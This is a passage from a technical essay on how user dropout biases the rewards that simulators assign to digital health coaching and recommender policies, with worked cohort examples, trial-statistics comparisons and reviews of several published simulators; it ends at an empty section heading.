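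25 × (0.9^12 + 0.95 × 0.9^11 + … + 0.95^11 × 0.9) = 116,

so the average is (270 + 116)/1,000 = 0.39.

| What leavers keep | Responders leave at 5%, 12 weeks | Responders leave at 5%, 52 weeks | Responders leave at 15%, 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Gain fades by 20% a week | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Gain fades by 10% a week | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Half the gain, permanently | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
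| The whole gain | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At twelve weeks, a permanent loss of half the gain and a 10% weekly fade give the same average to two decimal places, but by the end of the year the averages differ more than fourfold. A developer who matches a simulator to a single twelve-week figure could therefore be badly wrong about the long run.

The bottom row equals the hypothetical answer only because responders get their full benefit from the first week. Suppose instead that the benefit grows by a twelfth of its full value with each week of coaching. If nobody left, the average after twelve weeks would still be 0.50. But the average responder is active for only 9.19 of the twelve weeks, so even if users who leave keep all they have gained, the enrolled-user average would be 0.5 × 9.19/12 = 0.38.

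If users keep no benefit after leaving, the average reward per enrolled user is 0.27. Multiplying the share of users remaining by the average benefit gives only 0.341 × 0.50 = 0.17, because it omits the covariance between benefit and staying, which is 0.10. If responders leave at 15% instead, the correct figure is 0.07, but the multiplication still gives 0.17. *Bayesian analysis of the causal reference-based model for missing data* (2025) describes the treatment policy effect as a weighted average over patterns of leaving. This average is reliable only if the effect assigned to each pattern suits the people in it, so we still need to know who leaves even when we count every enrolled user.

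### Why the reason for leaving matters

Two users who each gain 1,000 steps a day may both delete the app after four weeks. One has reached her goal and now walks to work from habit. The other walked only when his phone buzzed, got tired of the alerts, and left disappointed. Over the next eight weeks, she keeps the gain and he loses it. With reward set to zero after a user leaves, the simulator gives both the same reward.

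Both kinds of exit occur in digital health. Smith, Ward and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement and attrition in digital mental health*, use "e-attainment" to mean stopping because one has met personal goals, and add that people may have recovered or be applying elsewhere what they learned. *Barriers to and Facilitators for Using Nutrition Apps*, a systematic review, found four publications in which people stopped because they had reached a goal or formed a habit, and one in which they had given up on the goal. Kidman and colleagues list 22 reasons for abandoning an app, including lost data and an app that no longer runs on the user's phone. These technical reasons may be unrelated to benefit. Only six of the studies they reviewed had asked about reasons, so these findings don't show how common each kind of exit is.

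How long a gain lasts also depends on what the coaching does. *Developing and Evaluating Digital Interventions to Promote Behavior Change* notes that one intensive period may be enough to start a habit or teach a skill, while other users may need brief prompts for as long as the behaviour matters. A simulated coach that only prompts people should therefore have a much lower k₁ than one that teaches them to plan their walks.

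A simulator needs to record at least the week a user leaves, their benefit at that point, and their reason for leaving. It then needs to keep computing the user's outcome with and without the earlier coaching. Similarly, the FDA text requires trial researchers to define and accurately record why a patient stopped if their strategy depends on the reason. Each reason can then have its own rule for counting reward. If 60% of the 230 responders who left had reached their goal and kept all their benefit, and the rest lost all of theirs, the average across enrolled users would be (270 + 138)/1,000 = 0.41. If only 20% had reached their goal, it would be 0.32.

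A user's reason for leaving can't replace the benefit figure, though, because it depends on what the user had hoped for as well as on how much they improved. Someone who gained 500 steps may leave disappointed because they wanted 3,000.

Some exits should not count as intercurrent events. In Hernán and colleagues' example, a patient who stops a diabetes drug because he dislikes his doctor has departed from the treatment strategy, while one who stops because of serious side effects has followed it, because the strategy includes stopping in that case. Likewise, a coach might have a rule for discharging users once they can manage alone. Those discharges are part of the policy, so a hypothetical run in which "nobody leaves" should still include them.

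### Choosing a target

Simulations, like trials, serve different purposes, so the choice of strategy affects who can use the result. *Tools to help patients and other stakeholders' input* (2026) makes this argument for trials, where patients, clinicians and policymakers may each need the answer to a different question.

The hypothetical value is the natural target for understanding a mechanism. A developer who wants to know whether tailored messages produce more walking than generic ones wants an answer that doesn't change whenever the leaving rule does. Wang and colleagues choose this target for off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well another would do. They estimate what the policy's value would be if no user's record had been cut short.

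Critics object that no such world exists, and Heinrich and colleagues describe it as one where someone has found a "magical" way to make everybody adhere. That is a serious problem for claims about what patients will get, but much less so for questions about mechanism, where researchers routinely hold one thing fixed to study another. The origin of the simulator's response model is a harder problem. If its author fitted the model to people who stayed, its week 12 responses for people who left are extrapolations, however precise the output.

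A health service deciding whether to offer the coach needs the enrolled-user value, because it will offer the coach to everyone who signs up. Heinrich and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency recommends the treatment policy strategy for patients who discontinue treatment in depression drug trials, and expect the same to hold for internet programmes. The *MELODY trial*, which tests melatonin and a digital therapy for insomnia in young people with depressive symptoms, applies this strategy to all the main expected intercurrent events, to show how the treatments would work in ordinary care.

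A simulated enrolled-user value depends on assumptions about what happens to users after they leave the app, and in the two-type cohort those assumptions can nearly double it. Stopping the log at exit amounts to assuming that later reward is zero. A developer can report both ends of the range, 0.27 and 0.50, and narrow it by following up some real leavers. Heinrich and colleagues suggest collecting outcomes outside the programme, for instance by telephone, so that people who quit are still asked. If many leavers start another treatment, the enrolled-user value includes its effect, which can hide the fact that the coach does nothing.

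The active-user value suits questions about current users, such as whether the 341 people who still have the coach would lose much if the service closed tomorrow. For these questions, 0.79 is the right number, not 0.50. The active-user value is misleading for comparing two coaches, because the people who stay with one may differ from those who stay with the other. For the same reason, the FDA text warns against comparing groups of patients selected by what happened to them during treatment. It also advises reporting while-on-treatment results alongside the times at which patients stopped. That advice works well here because a reader who knows that the average is 0.79 and that 34.1% of users remain can multiply the two to get 0.27, the enrolled-user value if users keep no benefit after leaving.

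## When does the bias change which coaching policy looks best?

A developer choosing between two coaches mainly needs to know which is better. If the active-user average overstates both by 0.29, the better coach still comes out ahead, and by the correct margin. The ranking can change only when the two biases differ, and it reverses when the worse coach's bias exceeds the better coach's by more than the true difference between the coaches.

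### When the bias cancels

By Meng's formula, two policies have the same bias if they match in the correlation between benefit and still being active, the spread of benefit, and the share of users remaining, so the bias cancels when they are compared. Policies that differ in several of these quantities could also have equal biases, but only by coincidence.

In the version of the two-type cohort where responders leave at 5% a week, suppose a second coach gives every user 0.1 more benefit than the first, without changing when anyone leaves. After twelve weeks, the active-user averages are 0.89 for the second coach and 0.79 for the first, so the gap matches the true difference of 0.10. If the second coach instead raises only the responders' benefit by a fifth, to 1.2, the true averages are 0.60 and 0.50, but the active-user averages are 0.95 and 0.79. The better coach still has the higher average,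 but the gap is 0.16 instead of 0.10 because benefit varies more among its users, which makes its bias larger.

A coach that gives everyone 0.6 is also 0.10 better than the original. If the same people leave in the same weeks, its active-user average is 0.60, so it looks worse than the original, which averages 0.79. Both coaches keep 341 users, so comparing their dropout rates would not reveal the bias.

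All three cases follow from the covariance identity. Let D be a user's benefit under the second coach minus their benefit under the first. If each user is equally likely to stay under either coach, then

gap among active users = true gap + Cov(D, S_t) / E[S_t].

The comparison is unbiased when the users who would gain most from switching coaches are as likely to stay as anyone else. Adding 0.1 for everybody makes the gain from switching, D, the same for every user, so its covariance with staying is zero. The coach that gives everyone 0.6 improves most on the original for users who leave early, and does worse than the original for those who stay.

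This formula assumes that the choice of coach doesn't affect who leaves. That is reasonable for two wordings of the same weekly message, but not for two coaches that prompt people at very different rates. In that case both benefit and dropout change, so the developer has to work out each policy's bias separately.

### Equal dropout is no guarantee

In *Differential dropout and bias in randomised controlled trials*, Bell, Kenward and colleagues (2013) argue that similar dropout in both groups doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, though trial reports often treat it as a sign of one, and that unequal dropout doesn't always cause bias. They tested this on 10,000 simulated trials, each with 200 patients in two arms and quality of life measured three times. They deleted some patients' records and checked how well several analyses recovered the known treatment effect.

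Simulated dropout was either 30% in each arm, or 20% in the treatment arm and 40% in the control arm. In the "same direction" version, patients in both arms left when their quality of life was low. In the "different direction" version, treated patients left when they were doing well, and control patients left when they were doing badly. A coaching trial could easily resemble the "different direction" version if coached users leave because they have reached their goal and uncoached users leave because they have given up.

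The table gives the size of the error as a percentage of the true effect, for patients whose quality of life declined steadily. The simplest analysis compares only those who completed the trial. The other, a mixed model, accounts for the missing final scores of patients who left by using their earlier scores.

| Dropout | Who leaves | Completers only, MAR | Mixed model, MAR | Completers only, MNAR | Mixed model, MNAR |
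|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% in each arm | Those doing badly, in both arms | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% treated, 40% control | Those doing badly, in both arms | 26% | 0% | 35% | 18% |
| 30% in each arm | Treated doing well, controls doing badly | 60% | 0% | 80% | 40% |
| 20% treated, 40% control | Treated doing well, controls doing badly | 61% | 0% | 82% | 41% |

In the top row, the biases cancel even under MNAR because the arms match in dropout rate and in who leaves. The third row also has equal dropout rates, but the completers-only analysis underestimates the true effect by 60% under MAR. The fourth row makes the rates unequal too, which adds only one percentage point to that error. Unequal rates can also leave the estimate unbiased. The mixed model had no error under MAR with either set of unequal rates, and the completers-only analysis had none when patients left purely by chance.

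Some corrections for dropout gave worse results than no correction. Carrying each patient's last score forward underestimated the effect by 22% with equal dropout and by about 40% with unequal dropout, even when patients left purely by chance. A simulator that keeps a user's step count fixed from the week they leave uses the same method.

Bell and colleagues found similar errors in data from a real trial of two treatments for advanced kidney cancer. They filled in the missing scores of 197 patients, which gave a complete dataset with a 7.2-point difference between the arms, then deleted scores in several patterns. When 41% of one arm and 44% of the other dropped out, comparing only completers gave a difference of 4.5 points. The same comparison gave 12.5 points when 51% of the control arm and 25% of the experimental arm dropped out, and 2.0 when those rates were reversed. The mixed model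 gave 7.2 points in two of these cases and 8.5 in the third.

In *Testing Attrition Bias in Field Experiments*, Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra (2022) reviewed 96 economics experiments. Researchers tested whether dropout rates differed between groups in 79% of the experiments, but in only 61% did they test whether the people who stayed, or those who dropped out, were similar across groups at the start. Ghanem and colleagues prove that equal dropout rates are not necessary for a valid comparison, and are sufficient only with further assumptions.

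They also test separately whether a comparison is valid for respondents and for everyone who enrolled. In four published experiments with high attrition, about two-thirds of the outcomes passed both tests. The rest passed for respondents but failed for everyone who enrolled. The coach that gave everyone 0.6 is an example, because it really does less than the original for the people who remain but more for everyone who enrolled.

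Their tests compare baseline outcomes, such as step counts before coaching began, across those who stayed and those who left in each group. A developer can run them on any simulated cohort, but they will miss a link between benefit and dropout if benefit is unrelated to baseline outcomes. *Trial arm outcome variance difference after dropout as an indicator of missing-not-at-random* (Hazewinkel, Tilling and colleagues, 2023) proposes another warning sign: a difference in the spread of outcomes between the arms after dropout. The argument assumes that treatment helps everyone equally. A coach that helps half its users a lot and the rest not at all may widen the spread even if nobody drops out, so the check can raise a false alarm for the coaches where selection matters most.

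### A reversal between two policies

Suppose policy A gives every user a benefit of 0.5 and has a weekly dropout hazard of 10%. Policy B gives half its users a benefit of 0.9, with a hazard of 5%, and the other half nothing, with a hazard of 20%. B's true average benefit is 0.45, so A is slightly better for the people who enrol, while they have the coach.

Each policy starts with 1,000 users. After twelve weeks, A has 282 left and an active-user average of 0.50. B has 270 users who benefit and 34 who don't, so its average is 0.9 × 270/304 = 0.80. B takes the lead after two rounds of departures. Pooling every active week narrows the gap, but B still leads by 0.60 to 0.50. Comparing retention doesn't help either, because B loses users faster at first but has slightly more than A from the tenth week on.

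One correction is to score everyone who left as zero, which brings all 1,000 users back into the average. B still scores higher, by 0.24 to 0.14. If people lose their whole gain when they leave, this lead is not a bias, because B does more good at week 12 when the users who benefit from it stay. If leavers keep their whole gain, A scores higher, by 0.50 to 0.45. The order therefore switches at some share of the gain kept between none and all, which a sensitivity analysis can locate.

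Two more policies show how much the rankings can differ. Policy C has the same benefits as B but sends so many messages that 15% of responders and 40% of the others leave each week. Half of Policy D's users gain 1.2, then tend to feel they have finished and leave at 20% a week. The other half gain nothing and leave at 5% a week.

| Policy | Users active after 12 weeks | Active-user average | Enrolled-user average, leavers keep nothing | Enrolled-user average, leavers keep everything |
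|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 282 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| B | 305 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| C | 72 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| D | 305 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.60 |

Policy C has the highest active-user average of the four because it has driven away nearly all the users it wasn't helping, along with most of those it was helping. Policy D has the lowest average, but it is the best policy if its users keep what they gained and the worst if they keep nothing. B and D have identical retention curves, so usage data can't distinguish them without a measure of who benefits.

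A coach can also lower the total when dropout is unrelated to benefit. In *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026) consider a streaming service that puts an advertisement between streams. They started with 14 days of click records for 41,768 users who had all been treated the same, then added an artificial rise in ad clicks that faded with time and made more of the treated users leave. Over 100 simulations, the average effect was +0.32 clicks in the first week and 0.02 per active user in the long run. The total number of clicks per user over the 14 days, counted until the user left, fell by 0.70. It would have fallen even if the users who left had been typical of the rest.

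Simionato and colleagues also describe a case closer to policy B, in which a feature benefits the most engaged users in the long run but drives away less engaged ones. The average over active users rises, while the total stays about the same.

### Ma's model of a recommender with churn

The cohorts so far only shrink. A real service also gains users, and Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, works out what happens to an average when it does. In each period one unit of new users arrives. Each has a trait *x* that the system can see and a trait *e* that it can't, and each trait is either 3/4 or 1/4. The system gives a user recommendations of quality *q*, and the user then leaves for good with probability

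(1 − *q*)(1 − *e*).

Users stay longer when recommendations are better and when *e*, in effect their hidden loyalty, is high. Under the existing algorithm, *q* equals *x*, so half of new users get a quality of 0.75 and half get 0.25, for an average of 0.5.

A parameter α, between 0 and 1/2, sets the correlation between the two traits. A share α of new users is high on both, the same share is low on both, and the rest are split equally between the two mixed types. The correlation is therefore 4α − 1.

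The population eventually reaches a steady state in which departures of each type equal arrivals. The number of users of a type is then its arrivals divided by its probability of leaving. With α = 1/4 the traits are independent and each type makes up a quarter of arrivals. Users high on both leave with probability 1/16 and make up 56% of the active population. Users low on both leave with probability 9/16 and make up only 6%. Adding up the four types for any α gives

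average quality among active users = (8α + 3)/(8α + 6).

This is 0.625 when the traits are independent and approaches 0.7 as α nears 1/2. It approaches 0.5, the correct figure for new users, only as α nears 0. In that limit, everyone who gets good recommendations is disloyal and everyone who gets bad ones is loyal, so all users leave at the same rate. A developer who draws hidden loyalty independently of quality still gets a biased average, because quality also affects who leaves. Independence would remove the bias only if recommendation quality had no effect on whether users stayed.

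Ma then introduces a new algorithm with α = 1/4. It raises quality for the badly served half of new users from 0.25 to 0.4375 and lowers it for the other half from 0.75 to about 0.703. Suppose a developer runs a one-period A/B test, randomly assigning existing users to the old or new algorithm. By Ma's formulas, average quality in the test is 0.637, up from 0.625, and churn is 13.6%, down from 14.1%. The new algorithm looks better on both measures, but in the long run average quality falls to 0.611 and the population shrinks by 3.5%. In Ma's simulation of a full launch, the number of users rises for two periods and stays above its old level until the seventh.

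The test uses the mix of users that the old algorithm built up. The improvement for badly served users shows up quickly because they come and go quickly. The small loss for well-served users takes longer to appear because they normally stay for many periods, but they outnumber badly served users three to one. Ma finds reversals of this kind only where the proportional gain for the badly served group is more than nine times the proportional loss for the other.

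Ma describes the new algorithm as harmful, and it is by the measures in the model. But someone who joins under it gets better recommendations on average, 0.57 instead of 0.50. By the same formulas, the average stay drops from 7.11 periods to 6.86, and the total quality a user receives before leaving drops from 4.44 to 4.19. So the new algorithm is better if the target is quality for everyone who enrols, and worse if it is total quality received before leaving.

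The model is proof that these reversals can happen, but not of how often they do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities, who largely agreed that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. It cites an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of them. The participants thought published accounts overstate reversals because reversals make better stories.

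This is reassuring about short tests, but less so about active-user averages. The workshop's standard problem was to predict the number of daily active users after six months, which falls when people leave, whereas the average in policy C rises. Sigerson and colleagues add that systematic public evidence is scarce, that companies tend to end tests with very large effects early, and that short tests include too many highly active users.

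In one of their exceptions, which is close to coaching, Facebook began sending people only the notifications most relevant to them. Time spent on the service fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group. A coach that prompts less may also look worse for the first few weeks.

### What each reward rule pays a policy to do

These problems get worse when the reward is used to train a policy as well as to compare finished ones. Training reinforces whatever raises the reward, including behavior that changes which participants stay long enough to be counted.

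Under an active-user average, losing anyone whose benefit is below the average raises the score. The two-type cohort starts with an average of 0.50. If a coach annoyed all 500 non-responders into leaving in the first week, the average would double to 1.00, although no one's benefit had increased. A reinforcement-learning coach normally maximises the total reward from each user, so training gives it no incentive to drive non-responders away. The incentive returns if developers train several coaches and choose the one with the best average per active week, or if they repeatedly refit a model to the remaining users.

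*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studied the second case. In its model, users are more likely to quit if the system serves them badly, and the system then retrains on data from the remaining and new users. One simulation began with two groups of 1,000 users and similar, high accuracy for both. Chance errors led a few members of one group to quit. The retrained model then fitted the other group slightly better, so the first group lost more members. After 500 rounds, the first group had almost disappeared from the data.

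They give a simpler example in which the system must choose one setting for everybody. Half the users prefer −1 and half prefer +1, and people leave faster the further the setting is from what they want. A setting of 0 treats both groups equally, but it is unstable because any small imbalance grows. The only other resting points are −1 and +1. A coach that sends everyone the same number of prompts could similarly drift towards the users who like that number, even if nobody designed it to.

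Such a system's measured performance may improve as this happens. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that overall accuracy can rise while the neglected group's accuracy falls, because a shrinking group counts for less. Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy is to minimise the worst loss over many reweightings of the users, which gives more weight to whoever the system is serving badly. This makes sense if a better coach could help those users, but if no message would help them, it makes the coach worse for everyone else.

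A running total that stops when the user leaves has a different fault. Losing a user who still has a positive reward never raises the total, which rules out policy C's worst behaviour. But the total leaves out any benefit after the user leaves, so a user who has learned to manage alone counts for less than one who still needs reminding. Over twelve weeks, policy A has a running total of 3.59 per enrolled user and policy D has 2.79. If gains last after leaving, D's users are better off, with 7.2 against 6.0 for A's. Training a coach on this total discourages it from teaching people what would let them stop using it.

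The fault is larger when the reward is the total step count, as in Karine and Marlin's simulator, rather than the extra steps the coach produced. Keeping someone who would walk 9,000 steps a day anyway then yields more reward than keeping someone the coach has helped go from 2,000 to 4,000, so the coach should take more care to keep the first person.

### Departing bandits

*Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) analyses a bandit problem in which dissatisfied users may leave. In a bandit problem, a system repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the rewards. Here the system recommends a category of article, and the user clicks with probability *P*. The user always stays for another round after clicking, but leaves with probability Λ after not clicking. The system's return is the total number of clicks before the user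 leaves.

If all users are alike, the chance of losing one in any round is Λ(1 − *P*), so they stay for 1/(Λ(1 − *P*)) rounds on average. The expected number of clicks is therefore

*P* / (Λ(1 − *P*)),

and the best category is the one with the highest value of this ratio. It need not be the one people click most. Suppose users click on sports 60% of the time and half of those who don't click leave, while they click on economics 50% of the time and only a fifth of those who don't click leave. Sports yields 0.6/(0.5 × 0.4) = 3 clicks per user, and economics yields 0.5/(0.2 × 0.5) = 5. Clicks per active round would favour sports.

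When a system cannot tell two types of user apart, the fact that a user has stayed is evidence of their type. In Ben-Porat and colleagues' example, everyone leaves after the first recommendation they don't click. Type x makes up 40% of new users and clicks on category 1 with probability 0.5 and category 2 with probability 0.4. For type y, the probabilities are 0.28 and 0.39. Category 2 is the better choice at first because most new users are type y. But type x users are slightly more likely to click on it and stay, so by the seventh round they make up about 44% of the remaining users, and the best policy switches to category 1.

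The policy can thus use the selection that biases an average over survivors. In this example, it gains only about 0.00001 clicks per user over always recommending category 2. The gain would be larger where the types differ more in how long they stay.

Experimenting is also riskier when people can leave. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a music service that tries an unconventional genre on a new listener. The reaction would reveal a lot about the listener's taste, but the listener may leave if they dislike the genre. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences*, show that in a model of this problem the best policies stop exploring after a finite time. Similarly, a coach may lose users who dislike its early messages before it finds one that would have worked for them.

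### Penalties for leaving

In departing bandits, a separate penalty for an exit is unnecessary because the system already loses the user's future clicks. Many designers add one anyway, and its size can determine which policy ranks highest.

The table compares policy A with a gentle coach, which gives everyone a benefit of only 0.2 but loses just 3% of users a week, and a silent step-counting app, which helps nobody and loses 1% a week. It shows each policy's running total per enrolled user over twelve weeks, after subtracting the penalty for users who left.

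| Penalty for each departure | Policy A | Gentle coach | Silent app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.59 | 2.04 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2.87 | 1.73 | −0.11 |
| 10 | −3.59 | −1.02 | −1.14 |
| 100 | −68.17 | −28.57 | −11.36 |

Policy A looks best when the penalty is below about 3.8, and the gentle coach looks best at 10. At 100, doing nothing looks best. Wang and colleagues mention both 10 and 100 as common choices, and the simulation provides no basis for choosing between them.

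A single penalty also treats all departures as equally bad, although only users whose gains fade lose anything by leaving. The running total already includes that loss up to week 12 because it omits rewards after a user leaves, so a penalty for the same weeks counts the loss twice.

A twelve-week total misses benefit after week 12, which a developer can calculate instead of guessing at a penalty. If dropout hazards stay constant and gains end when a user leaves, a user still active at week 12 will stay another ten weeks on average under policy A, which adds 5 units of benefit, and another 33 weeks under the gentle coach, which adds 6.7. Adding these amounts for the users who remain raises A's total to 5.0 and the gentle coach's to 6.7, while the silent app's stays at zero.

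## What do existing simulators assume about benefit and leaving?

A simulator's equations contain a dependence between benefit and leaving even if its authors never mention one. A reader can identify it by finding what makes a simulated user leave, then checking whether the same thing changes how much that user gains from the coach. Six simulators built for walking coaches and similar health apps differ considerably in this dependence, and in several of them no user leaves.

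### Leaving because of badly aimed messages

The walking simulator described in the first section extends an earlier one by Karine, Klasnja and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Context Inference Error and Partial Observability*. They added disengagement risk to represent people who abandon an intervention, for instance because it seems of little use to them. Each day the coach takes one of four actions, with these default effects:

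| Message | Disengagement risk | Habituation | Extra steps that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | Shrinks by 10% | 0 |
| Generic | Shrinks by 10% | Rises by 0.05 | 50 × (1 − *h*) |
| Tailored to the right context | Shrinks by 10% | Rises by 0.05 | 200 × (1 − *h*) |
| Tailored to the wrong context | Rises by 0.4 | Rises by 0.05 | 0 |

Here *h* is the habituation level after the message, between 0 and 1. An episode lasts at most 50 days and ends early if the risk reaches 1 in the 2023 version, or passes 0.99 in the 2024 version by Karine and Marlin. The reward is the whole step count, but the 2024 default gives each user a base of only 0.1 steps, so nearly all of the reward is benefit.

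A wrongly tailored message is the only kind that raises the risk, and it adds no steps, so users move towards leaving on days when they gain nothing. Starting from zero risk, any three wrong messages within five days end the episode. Suppose a coach sends a message every day, tailored to its best guess of the context. If it is wrong 10% of the time, it loses 0.9% of its users in the first five days. At 30% it loses 16%, and at 40% it loses 32%.

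The apparent negative dependence between response and dropout comes from the messages, not from differences between users. In the 2023 version, all users have the same parameters, so no user is more responsive than another. The 2024 version lets users differ in how fast their habituation and risk rise and fall, by up to 25% either way in its main experiments, but draws each rate separately. The gains of 50 and 200 steps are the same for everyone. Users who habituate slowly gain more over several weeks, but their risk is no more likely to rise slowly than anyone else's.

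As a result, leaving causes no bias for a coach that sends a tailored message every day. At the start of day 10, a user who has had no wrong messages and a similar user who is close to leaving have the same expected gain for that day, because the simulator draws a new context at random each time. The average gain over everyone active at the start of a day is therefore the same as if nobody had left. An analyst can still introduce bias by deleting the last day of each departed user's log. That day's message was always wrong, so deleting it makes the coach look better than it is.

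A coach that adapts to its users can create a link between benefit and dropout. Suppose it waits for habituation to fade before sending another message, so it messages slow habituators every second day and fast ones every third day. Apart from day-to-day noise, dropout risk changes only when a message arrives, so both groups receive the same number of messages on average before leaving. The fast habituators benefit less but take 50% longer to leave. This positive dependence between benefit and dropout comes entirely from the coach's schedule.

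A negative dependence appears if some users' contexts are easier for the coach to judge than others'. Suppose the coach misjudges the context 10% of the time for 500 users and 40% of the time for another 500. Overall, 75% of messages would be right. After five days, 496 of the first group and 341 of the second remain, and 78% of the messages to these remaining users would be right. The published simulator sets one error rate for a whole run, so a developer would have to pool two runs to get this cohort.

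The equations leave out the reason Karine and colleagues gave for modelling disengagement. Habituation does not affect the risk of leaving. If a coach always knows the context and sends a correctly tailored message every day, a user who starts with no habituation gains 1,900 steps in total, all before day 20, when habituation reaches its maximum. After that, the messages add no steps, but each one lowers the risk of leaving by a tenth. Nobody in this simulator quits because the messages have stopped working or because they have reached a goal.

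A coach that can see the risk can prevent every departure. With default settings and no noise, a wrong message ends the episode only if the risk is already above 0.59. The coach can switch to generic messages, which are always safe, when the risk is above that level. After two wrong messages in a row from a fresh start, three generic ones bring the risk back below 0.59. If training produces a policy like this, the simulated cohort will have no dropout to study.

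Both papers also test coaches with less information. Karine and colleagues found that hiding habituation and risk from the coach severely harmed policies learned by estimating the value of each action, but did much less harm to those learned by adjusting the policy directly. Karine and Marlin report average totals of around 3,000 steps per episode when the coach could infer the context almost perfectly, and below 2,000 when it was wrong 26% of the time. These totals include every user who started, and steps after an exit count as zero. The drop therefore includes both steps lost to messages that did nothing and steps lost because users left early, and the totals alone can't separate the two.

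### Fitting a cohort to the days before dropout

A developer can fit a separate set of equations to each person in a real dataset instead of choosing parameters by hand. Gao, Lai and colleagues did this in *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times* (2025), using 42 users from HeartSteps V2, a trial of an app that prompts people to be active. Nine of the 42 dropped out, meaning they no longer wore their Fitbit at least eight hours a day. Gao and colleagues deleted the days after each dropout and fitted the equations to the rest. They then ran each simulated user for 252 days, the length of the trial they were planning.

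In simplified form, each user has three equations:

steps after a decision = usual steps + response to a prompt, if sent + noise

engagement today = carry-over from yesterday + effect of today's prompts + noise

reward today = effect of steps + effect of engagement + carry-over from yesterday + noise.

Engagement measures how much the person viewed the app's pages over the past week. The reward is their commitment to being active. HeartSteps V2 had too few survey answers about commitment, so Gao and colleagues estimated it, largely from unprompted bouts of walking. They also set a minimum of zero on the response to a prompt, reasoning that nobody would deliberately walk less after receiving one.

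None of these equations includes dropout. Engagement has a minimum, equivalent to a week without page views, and a simulated user can stay there for months while prompts still add steps. One real participant dropped out on day 63, but the simulated version continues to day 252, reusing the person's recorded day-to-day noise about four times. Nine of 42 people dropped out within 83 days, which implies a weekly hazard of about 2%. At that rate, about half the users would have left by day 252.

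The testbed therefore estimates how each coach would do if everybody stayed, which is the hypothetical strategy described earlier. It has strengths for this purpose, since its simulated users differ from each other in ways that real people did, and it models the harm of prompting too often. Gao and colleagues' own algorithm, which accounts for the delayed effects of prompts, beat simpler methods in every version of the testbed except one. Its advantage was clearest when prompts were more damaging to engagement. In the exception, prompts were more effective at producing steps, and algorithms that ignored delayed effects did about as well.

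That result might change if users could leave. In the testbed, a coach that sends too many prompts loses some reward but can recover by sending fewer. If low engagement made people delete the app, some of the loss would be permanent, and the simpler algorithms might do worse even where prompts are very effective.

The testbed can't show whether the people who respond best to prompts are the ones who stay. Unlike the 2024 walking simulator, though, it takes all of each simulated user's coefficients from one real person, so any correlation between responding to prompts and tiring of them carries over from the data. Gao and colleagues have published the testbed, so a developer could add a rule that ties leaving to engagement and see whether response and leaving are positively or negatively correlated. The answer would be rough, because it would rest on 42 people, and the records of those who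 left are shorter. The participant who left on day 63 has no recorded page views, so that person's engagement equation contains no information about how they lost interest.

### When engagement is the reward

*MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Ghosh, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that decides twice a day whether to send a message meant to help people aged 18 to 25 use less cannabis. It ran in a trial with 122 participants, each for 30 days, in spring 2024. To design the algorithm, Ghosh and colleagues built a simulated cohort from SARA, an earlier 30-day study of 70 people in the same age group.

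Much of the selection happened before the simulation began. SARA participants reported once a week how much cannabis they had used each day, so a skipped survey left a whole week of use unknown. Of the 2,100 daily values, 1,147 were unknown for this reason. Ghosh and colleagues removed everyone with more than 20 unknown days out of 30, which left 42 people, and fitted their models only to the 825 of 1,260 evenings with complete records. The 28 people they removed had mostly stopped answering, so the cohort provides little evidence about how messages affect people who lose interest early.

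The reward measures engagement, not cannabis use. Participants score 0 if they don't open the app or complete a check-in, 1 if they only browse, 2 if they complete the check-in, and 3 if they also report having thought about or used a suggestion. Ghosh and colleagues explicitly assume that more engagement leads to less cannabis use. This reward makes staying part of the definition of benefit, so a participant who has given up the app scores 0 even if they have also given up cannabis.

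The simulator runs every user for all 60 decision points and replays part of their behaviour from the SARA-based data. At each point, it looks up the person's app use, survey completion and cannabis use, then draws a reward based on these values and the coach's action. The coach's actions don't change the values it looks up at later points, so messages can't reduce cannabis use or drive a user away in this simulation, however many the coach sends. If someone stopped opening the app on day 18 of SARA, every simulated copy of that person has no app use on the evenings after day 18, whichever coach they get.

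SARA had only one decision point a day, so Ghosh and colleagues filled in the mornings by sampling whether each person completed a survey. They set the chance of completion to the person's average completion rate over the month. Someone who answered every day for 15 days and then stopped would have a 50% chance of answering on every morning of the month, and so would appear in the simulation as an irregular user who never leaves.

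The fitted models link benefit to engagement. For most of the 42 people, a message raised the expected reward more when they were using the app and completing surveys. If low engagement counts as leaving, then benefit and leaving are negatively correlated. Part of this correlation may be circular, because completing the survey also earns a score of 2 or 3.

Ghosh and colleagues tested their algorithm in nine versions of the cohort. One kept the effects estimated from SARA, where a message raised the reward by about 0.12 standard deviations. For the others, they first adjusted each person's coefficients so that messages would help, then scaled the coefficients to give effects of about 0.15 or 0.3. In some versions, messages worked better in the morning than in the evening, or the reverse, and in some the effect faded to zero by day 30. These changes apply the same multiplier to every user.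 The tests therefore show whether the algorithm can cope with larger, smaller or fading benefits, but not what happens if the people who benefit most are also the quickest to disengage.

### Unanswered surveys and perceived usefulness

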